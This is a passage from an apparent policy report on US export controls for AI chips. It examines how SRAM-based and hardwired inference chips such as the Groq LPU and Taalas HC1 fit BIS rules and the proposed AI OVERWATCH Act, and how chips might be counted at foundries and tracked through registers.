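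### The memory limit does not count SRAM

A limit on memory bandwidth makes sense for GPUs because bandwidth determines how fast they can generate a response for a single user. A chip with modest computing power could still be excellent for inference, and its total processing performance (TPP) alone would not show this.

BIS's limit on memory bandwidth covers only DRAM. It applies to the bandwidth between the processor and any DRAM chip, whether the DRAM is in the same package, as HBM is, or elsewhere on the board. This includes DRAM reached by an unusual route, unless the exporter has already counted that bandwidth in the figure for connections to other chips. SRAM does not count, because it is part of the processor. An exporter can therefore declare almost no DRAM bandwidth for a chip that keeps its weights in SRAM, even if the chip's memory bandwidth is very high.

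According to Nvidia's published figures, each Groq 3 LPU performs about 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of about 150 terabytes per second. None of that SRAM bandwidth counts towards the January limit, although it is 23 times the limit and 31 times the H200's bandwidth.

Each LPU has so little memory that a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would need at least 140 of them. But anyone who buys enough LPUs gets very fast inference, and the DRAM limit doesn't prevent this.

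The LPU's TPP is as easy to calculate as the H200's. It is 1,200 × 8, or about 9,600, which is twice the limit in 3A090.a. The chip therefore needs a licence for China, but its TPP is less than half the January rule's maximum. The conclusion does not depend on the chip's exact speed, because any chip that does at least 600 trillion but fewer than 2,625 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of at least 4,800 but less than 21,000.

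People often describe a chip as "within the rules" without saying which rules they mean. If a chip falls below the limits in 3A090, its exporter needs no licence under that entry, although separate controls on military users may still apply. A chip like the H200 or the LPU needs a licence but may qualify for case-by-case review, in which BIS can refuse the application. If a chip exceeds the January limits, BIS will presume that the application should be refused.

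The LPU might not qualify for review at all. In its summary of the January rule, BIS says that the policy covers chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out, two months before Nvidia unveiled the LPU. The binding text that follows does not include this condition, but it ties exports to the amount already shipped to American customers, so Nvidia would have to sell LPUs in the United States before it could export any to China under this policy.

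### The dispute over LPUs for China

News organisations have twice reported that Nvidia intended to sell LPUs in China, and Nvidia denied it both times. In March 2026, Reuters reported, citing two sources, that Nvidia was preparing a version of its Groq chips for the Chinese market. One source said the chips were neither downgraded nor made specifically for China, but could be adapted to work with other systems, according to *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market*, the version of the story carried by The Indian Express. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the story "totally false" two days later.

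The technology publication The Information reported on the subject again in August, citing two Nvidia employees. Tom's Hardware summarises the report in *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*. The employees said that Nvidia already had several orders and would begin small shipments by the end of 2026. According to the report, the chip was the same as the ordinary Groq 3 LPU, which already complied with US rules, so Nvidia had changed only the software that divides work between the LPU and a GPU. The change would let the LPU run beside processors available in China instead of Nvidia's Vera Rubin, which Nvidia cannot sell there.

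If Nvidia's figures for the chip are right, "complied" can only mean that the LPU is eligible for a licence, not that Nvidia could ship it without one.

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the report was incorrect, that it had no LPU sales in China "today" and that it had no "China-specific LPU product" in its plans. Tom's Hardware notes that this is narrower than Huang's denial in March. Nvidia's statement would not rule out later sales of the ordinary LPU. The sources in both stories had described roughly that, but they were anonymous, and no shipment has been confirmed. The Information said it was unclear whether the Chinese government, which had blocked purchases of an earlier Nvidia chip, would let the orders proceed.

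The reported software change matters even if Nvidia never sells an LPU in China. The January rule assesses each type of chip separately. It would limit a GPU's DRAM bandwidth, but an LPU beside that GPU could take over the part of the work that depends most on bandwidth. Two chips that each meet the limits could then make a much faster inference system than one would expect from either chip's figures.

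### Estimating the TPP of a hardwired chip

Taalas advertises the HC1 in tokens per second, so an outsider has to estimate its operations per second. For each token, the chip multiplies roughly every weight in the model once and adds the product to a total. At Taalas's figure of 17,000 tokens per second for one user, that gives

17,000 × 2 × 8 billion = 272 trillion operations per second

If the numbers being multiplied have 8 bits, the TPP is 272 × 8, or about 2,180. The chip measures 815 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2.7. The HC1 would then fall just outside 3A090.b, because its TPP is too low for the row that starts at 2,400 and its density is too low for the row that starts at 3.2. It would be covered if it were about 10 per cent faster.

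This estimate assumes that the chip serves one user at a time, that its advertised speed is its theoretical peak, and that 8 bits is the right bit length. Changing these assumptions changes whether export rules cover the chip.

| Simultaneous users at full speed | Bit length | TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1,632 | 2.0 | Not covered |
| 1 | 8 | 2,176 | 2.7 | Not covered |
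| 1 | 16 | 4,352 | 5.3 | 3A090.b |
| 2 | 8 | 4,352 | 5.3 | 3A090.b |
| 3 | 8 | 6,528 | 8.0 | 3A090.a |

The rule uses the longer of the two inputs, so the three or six bits in which Taalas stores the weights are not enough alone to put the HC1 in the top row. The other input is an activation, one of the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer of the network. Designers commonly give activations 8 or 16 bits, and the choice between 8 and 16 is enough to decide whether the HC1 is covered.

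The number of users could matter even more. A transformer processes each token in a series of layers, and a hardwired chip has separate circuits for the weights of each layer. While one user's token is in the tenth layer, the circuits for the other layers may be idle. If they could process other users' tokens in the meantime, the chip's total output would be much higher than its speed for one user. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so if all of them ran at once, the TPP would approach 70,000, far above the January limit of 21,000. Whether the HC1 can do this depends on circuit details that Taalas has not revealed. BIS would need those details to classify the chip, because the rule counts the theoretical peak.

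The rule measures the calculation D = A × B + C. On a GPU, A and B can be any numbers, but on the HC1 one of them is a weight that the foundry fixed during manufacture. A circuit can multiply by a known number using a few additions, or by looking up the answer among stored products, so an exporter could also argue that such a circuit never performs the operation in the rule.

BIS would probably reject that argument. The formula describes a result and does not require both inputs to be changeable. The list of covered chips also includes in-memory processors, which combine storage and arithmetic in a similar way. But the text leaves the question open. If multiplication by fixed weights did not count, the TPP would include only the chip's remaining arithmetic, such as the calculations for its small adapters. A hardwired chip could then become many times faster without coming under 3A090. Taalas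 or AMD could ask BIS for a formal classification (Federal Register, 2025), but the answer would apply to only one product.

The classification also determines whether later rules apply. The November 2026 limit on remote access covers data centres that use chips classified under 3A090 and related entries (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). At a TPP of 2,176 each, about 5,500 HC1s would have a combined TPP of 12 million. But if the HC1 is outside 3A090, an operator could install any number of them for Chinese customers without coming closer to the limit.

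The HC1 runs a small model that anyone can download, so none of this makes the chip itself dangerous. But its TPP would be the same if Taalas built a much more capable model of the same size into it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a separate export classification for model weights, but BIS never enforced the rule and, Morrison Foerster reports, removed the classification in November 2026. Exporters therefore no longer have that reason to consider which model a hardwired chip contains.

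### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would change

Congress has been considering a stricter definition. The AI OVERWATCH Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. A Senate version, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), was introduced in April. In June, the House committee's chairman, Brian Mast, proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The April and June versions contain the same definitions of chips.

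On 4 December 2026, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the defence bill, but Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it. Eastland's sources said that the Act had changed little, but her report describes a ban of at least 18 months on advanced chips. The ban in the June text has no end date, and that text freezes its technical limits for at least 24 months. The details below come from the June text and could differ in the final law.

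The Act divides chips into two groups. "Covered" chips would need a licence for export to China and a few other countries, and BIS would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving one. BIS would automatically refuse licences for "restricted" chips.

A chip would be covered if it met arithmetic limits much like those in 3A090, or if it had any of the following:

- DRAM bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second
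- interconnect bandwidth, meaning the speed of its connections to other chips, of at least 1,100 gigabytes per second
- a combined total of at least 1,700 gigabytes per second

These limits are a response to chips such as the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay just below the export limits. Khawam thinks the H20 probably falls below the Act's arithmetic limits too, but that its memory bandwidth may bring it under the Act. Nvidia rates that bandwidth at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, well above the Act's bandwidth limit.

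The same approach would work less well for SRAM chips. The Act does not define DRAM bandwidth, but the ordinary meaning of the term excludes SRAM, and the January rule excludes it too. The interconnect limit is more useful for these chips. Chips that share a large model usually need fast connections, so this limit could cover an SRAM chip even if its TPP is low. It would probably not cover the HC1, which needs no such connections.

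The date a chip went on sale would also matter. Older chips would be restricted only if their TPP reached 21,000, or if their TPP was at least 1,600 and their density at least 21. The H200, with a die of 814 square millimetres, has a density of about 19.4, so it would be covered but not restricted. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the limits for automatic refusal are almost the same as those in 3A090. Khawam explains that this would stop companies designing new products to fit just below the higher limits.

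| Chip | Estimated TPP | Export to China under current rules | Export to China under the June text of the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Licence needed; case-by-case review | Licence needed; BIS must notify Congress |
| Groq 3 LPU | 9,600 | Licence needed; may qualify for case-by-case review | Automatic refusal |
| Taalas HC1 (one user, 8 bits) | 2,176 | No licence needed under 3A090 | Below the numerical limits |

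The LPU would thus face a stricter rule than the H200, despite its lower TPP, because Nvidia launched it in March 2026. This would close the gap in the January rule for the LPU, but only because of its launch date and arithmetic performance. The HC1, which Taalas presented in February 2026, might need no licence if its TPP is estimated at 2,176, but BIS would have to refuse every application if the estimate were 2,400.

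BIS might still be able to cover a chip like the HC1, because the Act also includes products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those in 3A090. That phrase could help with designs nobody foresaw when setting the numerical limits, but it would also leave exporters less certain about their obligations. A hardwired chip can do a GPU's job for one model but none of the GPU's other jobs, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the two are equivalent.

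The freeze on technical limits would suit specialised chips poorly because their designs change quickly. BIS could apparently still amend 3A090. Since the Act covers anything classified there, an amendment would extend the licence requirement, but not by itself the list of restricted chips.

### Possible repairs

The most direct way to fix the January rule would be to count SRAM bandwidth as well as DRAM bandwidth, but BIS could not simply add the two under the present limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second. GPUs also contain SRAM, which they use for short-term storage during a calculation, and its bandwidth is much higher than that of HBM, so the limit would cover many ordinary processors. A better rule would count only the memory that holds a model's weights while the model runs, or set a separate limit for chips with large amounts of SRAM.

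The wording would also have to include read-only memory. The HC1 uses its 8 billion weights 17,000 times per second. A conventional chip with four-bit weights would need a memory bandwidth of about 68 terabytes per second to do the same, more than ten times the January limit. But a transistor that both stores a weight and multiplies by it does not send that weight anywhere, so an exporter could say that the chip has no memory bandwidth. BIS could deal with this by defining bandwidth as the number of weights the chip can use each second multiplied by the size of each weight.

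BIS could instead measure what chips produce by having a laboratory run a model and count the tokens. The January rule already requires independent tests. This method would work for a hardwired chip even if its designer kept the circuits secret. The test would have to use as many simultaneous users as the chip can handle. With only one user, an H200 running Llama 3.1 8B produces about 230 tokens per second, which would translate into a TPP of about 29 instead of 15,832.

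Even a well-designed output test would have serious drawbacks. Results would depend on the length of the prompts and answers, and better software could push a chip over the limit after its sale. A hardwired chip also cannot run a standard test model unless that is the model it contains, so the laboratory would have to adjust for the model's size. Even then, a chip with a small, very capable model might get a low score. Output tests therefore seem more useful for checking a designer's claims about unusual chips than for replacing TPP.

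Using transistor count avoids arguments about arithmetic and memory. BIS already uses it in its rules for foundries, which must presume that a chip with 30 billion or more transistors is covered unless an approved or authorised designer provides figures showing otherwise. The HC1 has 53 billion, so it would attract attention even though its estimated TPP is low. But large processors for other purposes also have tens of billions of transistors, so an export limit based on the count alone would cover many products that have nothing to do with AI.

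The count would work better as a trigger for closer review. Most GPUs and TPUs would still need only the present calculation. For a large chip with little or no DRAM, BIS could ask the designer for the length of both inputs to each multiplication, the most tokens the chip can process at once and the rate at which it uses stored weights. Designers already know these figures, and a laboratory could test the resulting speed. BIS would also have to state that multiplication by a fixed weight counts towards TPP, because otherwise the most specialised chips could stay outside the rule however fast they became.

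## Counting chips where they are made

A tracker can count chips at the factory without estimating their TPP, including chips that fall outside the export rules. A foundry prints many copies of a chip on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts the wafer into separate dies, so a tracker can count wafers, dies and finished packages. Barnett notes that a small number of plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips and that only a handful of companies supply those plants. Specialised chips depend on only some of these companies.

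### Where the supply chains meet

Design is the stage with the most companies. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security named 33 companies in its first list of trusted chip designers. They included Nvidia, AMD and Intel, as well as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Tesla and Cerebras, which all design their own AI chips. The list did not include the AI chip designers Groq, Etched and Taalas.

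Far fewer companies can manufacture these designs. BIS notes that only a small number of foundries can make chips that reach the limits in 3A090.a. TSMC makes every design in the table below except the LPU.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. SK Hynix is the largest, according to an article on SemiWiki, a forum for the chip industry. A GPU or TPU with HBM also needs advanced packaging to attach the memory, so a tracker can count these chips at the foundry, the memory makers and the packaging plants, and compare the results. Suppose a foundry reports 630,000 processors and each needs six stacks of HBM, as the H200 does. The memory makers should have delivered about 3.8 million stacks. If they delivered only 3 million, at most 500,000 processors can be complete, unless some memory came from an undeclared source. If they delivered 5 million, someone may be building processors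 that the foundry did not report.

This comparison is not possible for the LPU and the HC1 because they have no HBM. They can also skip the packaging step that attaches HBM, so the foundry's own figures matter much more.

| Design | Foundry | Can HBM deliveries confirm the count? | Can advanced packaging confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU (Nvidia H200) | TSMC | Yes | Yes |
| Google TPU | TSMC | Yes | Yes |
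| Etched system, 2026 | TSMC | Yes | Probably |
| Groq LPU | GlobalFoundries, then Samsung | No | No |
| Taalas HC1 | TSMC, on an older process | No | No |

The HC1's older process makes its production harder to estimate from outside. AI chips take up most of the world's HBM and much of its advanced packaging, so an analyst who knows the output of those industries can roughly work out how many GPUs they supplied. The HC1 is made on TSMC's 6-nanometre process, which is also used for chips in phones, network equipment and other products. An analyst who knew the total output of that process would still need TSMC's order records to work out how many of the wafers were for AI.

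Those records can also keep chips visible to trackers as the number of designers grows. If ten new companies design AI chips and all of them order from TSMC, a tracker still has one foundry to visit, and its accounts will list all ten. BIS relied on this when it made foundries, not designers, responsible for reporting. It reasoned that the few foundries could help verify the much larger number of designers and packagers they work with. Each new design still adds work, because someone has to find out what it can do.

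BIS could also compare the foundry's figures with the American shipments that applicants for China licences must declare under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026). These declarations cover only products that someone seeks to sell to China.

### From wafers to chips

The number of chips on a wafer depends mainly on their size. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area S, engineers often use the approximation

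dies per wafer = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

The formula divides the wafer's area by the die's area, then subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The HC1's die is 815 square millimetres and a standard wafer is 300 millimetres across, which gives 86.7 − 23.3, or about 63 whole dies. Ten thousand wafers can therefore produce at most about 630,000 HC1s. The H200's die is almost exactly the same size, so its limit is the same.

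Some of those dies won't work. If faults occur at random, the share of dies with no faults is e^(−DA), where D is the number of faults per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. With 0.1 faults per square centimetre, about 44 per cent of dies this large would have no faults, and 10,000 wafers would give about 280,000 of them. At half that fault rate, the same wafers would give about 420,000. These fault rates are only illustrative, since foundries rarely publish real ones.

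GPU makers sell many imperfect dies with the damaged parts switched off. Hardwired chips may be harder to salvage this way, because the damaged part may contain weights the model needs. An outsider who knows only the number of wafers could easily be wrong about the number of usable chips by a factor of two. A tracker inside the factory can count the dies that pass testing, but must also make sure the foundry destroys the rejects.

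A factory count can reveal more about a hardwired chip than about a GPU. The foundry needs a different pair of masks for each model that Taalas builds into the HC1. If the foundry records which masks it used on which wafers, a tracker can learn how many copies of each model the foundry has made. Factory records cannot show which model a GPU will run, because the owner chooses the model after delivery.

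The same feature could also make stockpiling easier. An HC1's transistors are the same whatever the model, so a foundry could process wafers up to the point where the versions start to differ and store them. Finishing a stored wafer would take less time than making one from scratch. A count of finished chips would not include the stored wafers.

For large models, a tracker also has to know how many chips make a complete system. DeepSeek R1 would need 84 chips at the HC1's density, each holding a different part of the model. Ten thousand wafers would produce at most 7,500 complete systems, and fewer if the foundry made too few of any one of the 84 chips.

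### The Sophgo order

In the best-known failure of control at a foundry, TSMC knew how many dies it had made but apparently not who would get them. The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, which names organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. A later rule stopped foundries that use American technology from shipping advanced chips to Huawei. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining equipment, could still order from TSMC. Clarke notes in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Sophgo was not on a restricted list.

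In October 2024, news organisations reported that TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes apart electronics to study them, had found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. According to PhoneArena, TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the US Commerce Department. TSMC matched the die to a design it had been making for Sophgo and stopped shipments to the company.

Sophgo denied any involvement, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. It said it had complied with all laws, had never done business with Huawei and had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove it. At that point Reuters could not determine how the die had reached Huawei. According to TechSpot, two unnamed people later told Reuters that Huawei had given the design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC. The match between the dies is physical evidence, but this account of how Huawei placed the order depends on anonymous sources.

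The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cited government officials who said that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei now had all of them (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*). Other estimates are higher: TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe over Chips* (2025) gives nearly 3 million, and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 2.9 million, made from wafers worth about $500 million.

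Patel's figures imply a price of about $170 per die. The order would have taken at least 46,000 wafers if the die were as large as the HC1's, or about 21,000 if it were half that size. Someone counting chips at the factory could hardly have missed an order this large, but would have recorded the dies under Sophgo's name.

TSMC may still be fined for the mistake. American rules allow fines of up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that the penalty could exceed $1 billion, which is twice Patel's estimate of the wafers' value. No such fine appears to have been issued by spring 2026. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) describes a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, as the most consequential of the year so far.

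PhoneArena reported that the United States would blacklist Sophgo. In January 2025 BIS added 16 entities, 14 in China and two in Singapore, to the Entity List in what it called the Foundry Entity List rule.

These measures came too late to keep the dies from Huawei. In October 2025 TechInsights found TSMC dies and an older type of HBM in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Each 910C combines two 910B dies, so 2.9 million dies would make 1.45 million processors.

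Huawei also needed HBM to turn those dies into useful processors, and Patel expected China to run short of it. Tracking HBM can therefore limit the damage when someone diverts GPU-like dies. It would not help with diverted dies that store model weights in SRAM or mask ROM, because those dies already contain the memory they need.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

Before the Sophgo case, BIS had told foundries to investigate any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. The HC1 would not have met this test, because it has 53 billion transistors but no HBM. By January 2025 BIS had found other weaknesses. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the export limits, and a customer could order a die with just under 50 billion, then have another company package it into something more powerful. A contract might forbid the foundry to examine the customer's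 design file, and even with the file, the foundry could find it hard to tell how fast the chip would be.

BIS therefore changed what a foundry must assume. The January 2025 rule applies to logic chips from 16/14-nanometre or more advanced processes, and to any with non-planar transistors. A foundry or packaging company that exports such a chip must presume that it falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

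- An approved or authorised designer provides figures for TPP and performance density that put the chip outside 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself and states that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. It must do this outside Macau, China and other countries under a US arms embargo.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved makes the same statement about the number of transistors. The original list had 24 companies, including TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries.

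BIS chose the production process and the transistor count because companies in the supply chain can check them. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the highest density the process allows. That estimate may be much too high, so for a borderline case the foundry can get a better figure from the design file. The limit applies to the total across all the advanced logic dies in a package, so a designer cannot avoid it by dividing a processor into several small dies.

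For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The rule gives no separate figure for 2028. Designers of SRAM and hardwired chips will therefore be able to use more transistors than GPU designers before reaching the limit.

That extra room could matter because a chip can be fast without having many transistors. According to Groq's published figures, its first LPU has 26.8 billion transistors and performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 6,000, well above the 4,800 limit in 3A090.a. An approved packager could truthfully say that the LPU has fewer than 30 billion transistors, and the presumption would no longer apply, even though the chip would still be subject to 3A090.a.

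Designers not on the approved list can use the first route if they count as "authorised". To qualify, they must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of countries that mostly belong to international export-control agreements, have no parent company in China or another embargoed country, and give the foundry information about themselves and their chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to tighten this arrangement on 13 April 2026. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer will count as authorised only if it has applied for approved status, and only for 180 days after applying. BIS expects the extension to add about 20 approved designers.

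The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also corrected the January 2025 rule's licence requirement, which originally covered 3A090.a chips worldwide. BIS has since dropped its worldwide framework, so the presumption probably matters most for shipments to countries where exports still need a licence.

The rule would have made the Sophgo order much harder to place. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been an approved or authorised designer, so TSMC could not have relied on its description of the chip. TSMC or an approved packager would have had to state the number of transistors in the finished package. A front company in an accepted country might still get through. For authorised designers, BIS therefore requires foundries to complete a questionnaire that covers, for example, whether the customer seems to be paying too much or has named a freight company as the final destination.

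### How the rule treats the HC1

TSMC makes the HC1 on a 6-nanometre process, so it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a. The HC1's 53 billion transistors exceed both the present limit and the higher limits planned for chips without HBM, so TSMC cannot overcome the presumption by stating the transistor count. To do that, it needs figures from an approved or authorised designer.

Before AMD bought it, Taalas could probably have qualified as an authorised designer, since its headquarters are in Canada. AMD is on the approved list, and if its approval extends to Taalas, TSMC can accept AMD's figures for the chip's TPP and density.

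The transistor count correctly identifies the HC1 as a chip worth examining, but the export rules leave room for very different estimates of its TPP. The decision then depends on how the chip's own designer calculates TPP.

A designer could also make smaller hardwired chips. The HC1 averages 65 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, a chip smaller than about 460 square millimetres would have fewer than 30 billion transistors and could hold up to about 4.5 billion weights. Two such chips in separate packages could run the 8-billion-weight model now built into one HC1, and neither would exceed the limit. They would have to exchange data, but far less than the chips in a training cluster do.

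AMD's purchase may also reduce what BIS learns about the number of HC1s. Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on the 3A090.a chips they make for authorised designers, including product names and quantities sold. These reports are the closest thing in the rule to a count at the factory, but foundries do not have to file them for approved designers, such as Nvidia, AMD and Alphabet. The rule therefore gives BIS more regular figures on a start-up's AI chips than on the GPUs that make up much of the market. The LPU and the HC1 now belong to approved companies' product lines, which leaves Etched as the main example of a specialised-chip maker whose output might appear in the reports.

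BIS could fix this by requiring production figures for every large AI chip, whoever designed it. This should add little work, since foundries already record how many wafers and dies they make for each customer. The reports would also have to include chips whose designers say they are below the limits. Otherwise, the HC1 could be left out of the count because of a disputed TPP calculation.

### Whether a custom order is harder to vet

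When Nvidia orders a GPU, TSMC knows the customer, and anyone can compare the product with public specifications and earlier models. A new company's custom chip may have neither, so the foundry has to rely more on the customer's description, which it may be unable to check without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

Sophgo's order for an AI chip looked plausible because the company specialised in AI chips for particular tasks, such as video analysis, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. Bitmain, whose chief reportedly co-founded Sophgo, also depended on TSMC for its mining chips, and the article describes it as unlikely that Bitmain would risk that relationship.

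Still, TSMC matched the die to Sophgo's design once TechInsights had found it in a Huawei product. Comparing designs can work if the foundry has something to compare them with. The size of the order was another clue, since a maker of video-analysis chips would need a great many customers to sell 2 or 3 million large AI dies.

The die in the Sophgo case was part of a general AI processor, so the case does not show that narrow chips are themselves more dangerous. The order was hard to question because a designer of specialised chips had placed it. As more companies order custom chips, a false order will be easier to disguise as a normal one.

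A hardwired design might be easier to check if the designer cooperated. The foundry could ask which model the chip contains, and an inspector could compare the wiring with that model's published weights. Taalas would have to explain how it turns weights into wiring, and the owner of a secret model would have to reveal its weights to the inspector.

### Chips made in China

None of these checks gives outsiders a count of the chips that Chinese foundries make for Chinese designers. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs* reports that export controls have encouraged Chinese companies to design custom chips instead of copying Nvidia's. These include Huawei's Ascend series, Cambricon's Siyuan series and Alibaba's Zhenwu M890. Others, such as Moore Threads, still concentrate on GPUs.

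A Morgan Stanley forecast cited by The Next Web gives Huawei 62 per cent of China's domestic market for AI processors in 2026, Cambricon 14 per cent, and Baidu and Alibaba about 5 per cent each. If this is right, four designers will account for about 86 per cent of the market, so production remains concentrated despite the change to custom chips. Huawei's Ascend processors can train models as well as run them, which makes them closer to a TPU than to a narrower chip like the HC1. The main obstacle to counting the four companies' chips is that foreign trackers cannot enter the factories.

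Outsiders have to multiply several uncertain figures instead:

chips per year = wafers per year × share used for AI × dies per wafer × share that work

Suppose a foundry processes 240,000 advanced wafers a year, each holding 63 dies. If 30 per cent of the wafers are for AI and 20 per cent of the dies work, it makes about 900,000 AI chips. If both figures are 60 per cent, it makes about 5.4 million. These numbers are invented, but they show how ordinary uncertainty about two inputs can change the estimate sixfold.

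Analysts can also estimate chip numbers from sales revenue if they know the average price. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, compared with $7.5 billion in 2025. But chips sold by a Chinese company can include dies made elsewhere. The Ascend 910Cs that TechInsights took apart contained dies from Taiwan, so counting them as Chinese production would overestimate what Chinese foundries could make.

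In June 2026 Representative Moylan of Guam offered an amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives that would require the Commerce Department to report such estimates every year. The report would cover how many AI chips each leading Chinese designer had produced, which foundries had made them, how much of the foundries' advanced capacity went to AI and what share of the chips worked. It would therefore include almost every figure in the formula above, as well as similar figures for HBM, which are needed to check the result.

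Estimates based on HBM would miss any Chinese chips designed like the LPU or the HC1. China's supply of HBM is limited, so a hardwired chip would avoid one of the country's main shortages. Chinese factories might also be able to make one. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, was already making a 7-nanometre phone chip for Huawei in 2023, and TSMC's 6-nanometre process is only slightly more advanced. However, a die as large as the HC1 could have a high failure rate, and there seems to be no public evidence that a Chinese company is producing hardwired chips in quantity.

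Congress is also considering limits on the machines that such production would need. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would restrict sales to China of deep-ultraviolet lithography systems, which print circuit patterns on wafers, and of advanced etching tools. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), allied countries would have 150 days to adopt similar restrictions before the United States acted on its own.

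The Act could make it easier to estimate a ceiling on Chinese production, because a factory can process only as many wafers as its machines allow, but it would not provide a count of the chips made. It would apply mainly to companies and their affiliates, including SMIC and Huawei, rather than to individual plants. Supporters want this change because a company can buy machines for an older factory and later move them to an advanced one. Such moves can also mislead a tracker who estimates output from what each plant was originally equipped to make.

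## Recording who buys, owns and rents the chips

A factory count does not show who has the chips afterwards. TSMC may have known exactly how many dies it made for Sophgo, but the dies still went to Huawei. A chip register would record who has each chip and be updated whenever the chip changes hands. American export paperwork already contains some of this information, but mostly as records of past shipments.

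### From a chip's first entry to its last

Sastry and colleagues describe a shared ledger to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Auditors would use it to detect diversion (the movement of chips to a forbidden buyer, place or use) and to decide who is liable. Sastry and colleagues credit the idea to Yonadav Shavit and to Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, who published their proposals in 2023.

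The first entry needs an identifier that stays with the chip. A printed serial number is cheap but easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues suggest a physically unclonable function, which recognises a chip by tiny differences that arise during manufacture. One version uses SRAM, a type of memory whose cells each settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The manufacturing differences make most cells settle the same way every time, in a pattern that varies from chip to chip. GPUs, LPUs and the HC1 all contain SRAM, so this could in principle work for all of them. The wiring that stores a hardwired chip's weights is the same in every copy, so it identifies the model but not the individual chip. Sastry and colleagues regard the cost of a reliable identifier as an open question.

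Later proposals differ mainly in what the register contains and who must keep it up to date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database of each chip's ownership history, location and declared use. Scher and Thiergart would require owners to register their chips and locations with a regulator and update the entry after a sale. They think a government could arrange this in less than a year. Ansari also thinks a register is feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023.

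*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making a chip's last recorded holder responsible if the chip goes missing. A seller would therefore want to report a sale promptly, and a buyer would want to check that every chip on the invoice had arrived. The plan relies on random audits rather than checks of every chip, because a data centre needs a great many chips to train a frontier model.

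The arithmetic supports this for GPUs. If a fraction f of an owner's chips is missing and an auditor checks n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is about

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose an owner has registered 100,000 chips and secretly sold 1,000 of them. An auditor who checks 300 of the registered chips at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner has sold only 10, the auditor would have to check about 26,000 for the same chance.

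Random audits are less reassuring for chips that are useful in small numbers. At the density Taalas plans for its next generation, ten hardwired chips could hold a complete model with 200 billion weights. Losing track of ten such chips might therefore matter, even though ten missing GPUs would hardly matter to someone worried about frontier training.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests another kind of spot check, in which a regulator asks an owner at short notice to send back particular chips. A GPU owner would lose a little capacity. But if 84 hardwired chips each held a different part of DeepSeek R1, removing one would stop the whole model unless the owner had a spare chip holding the same part. The regulator might have to wait for a planned shutdown or accept an inspection instead.

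The last entry records the chip's destruction. Without proof of destruction, an owner could report a working chip as broken and then sell it. Owners may discard hardwired chips sooner than GPUs, because they can load a newer model onto an old GPU but not onto an HC1. Many HC1s could therefore become unwanted while they still work. If their model later turned out to be dangerous, nobody could delete it, so the authorities would have to find and destroy each chip. They could begin the search with an accurate register.

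### Three routes from the factory

According to Avellar and Grunewald, some customers buy Nvidia's GPUs directly from the company, while others buy them from server builders such as Supermicro, Dell and Lenovo. A few large distributors also supply a much bigger network of resellers around the world. A GPU can therefore have several owners before anyone uses it.

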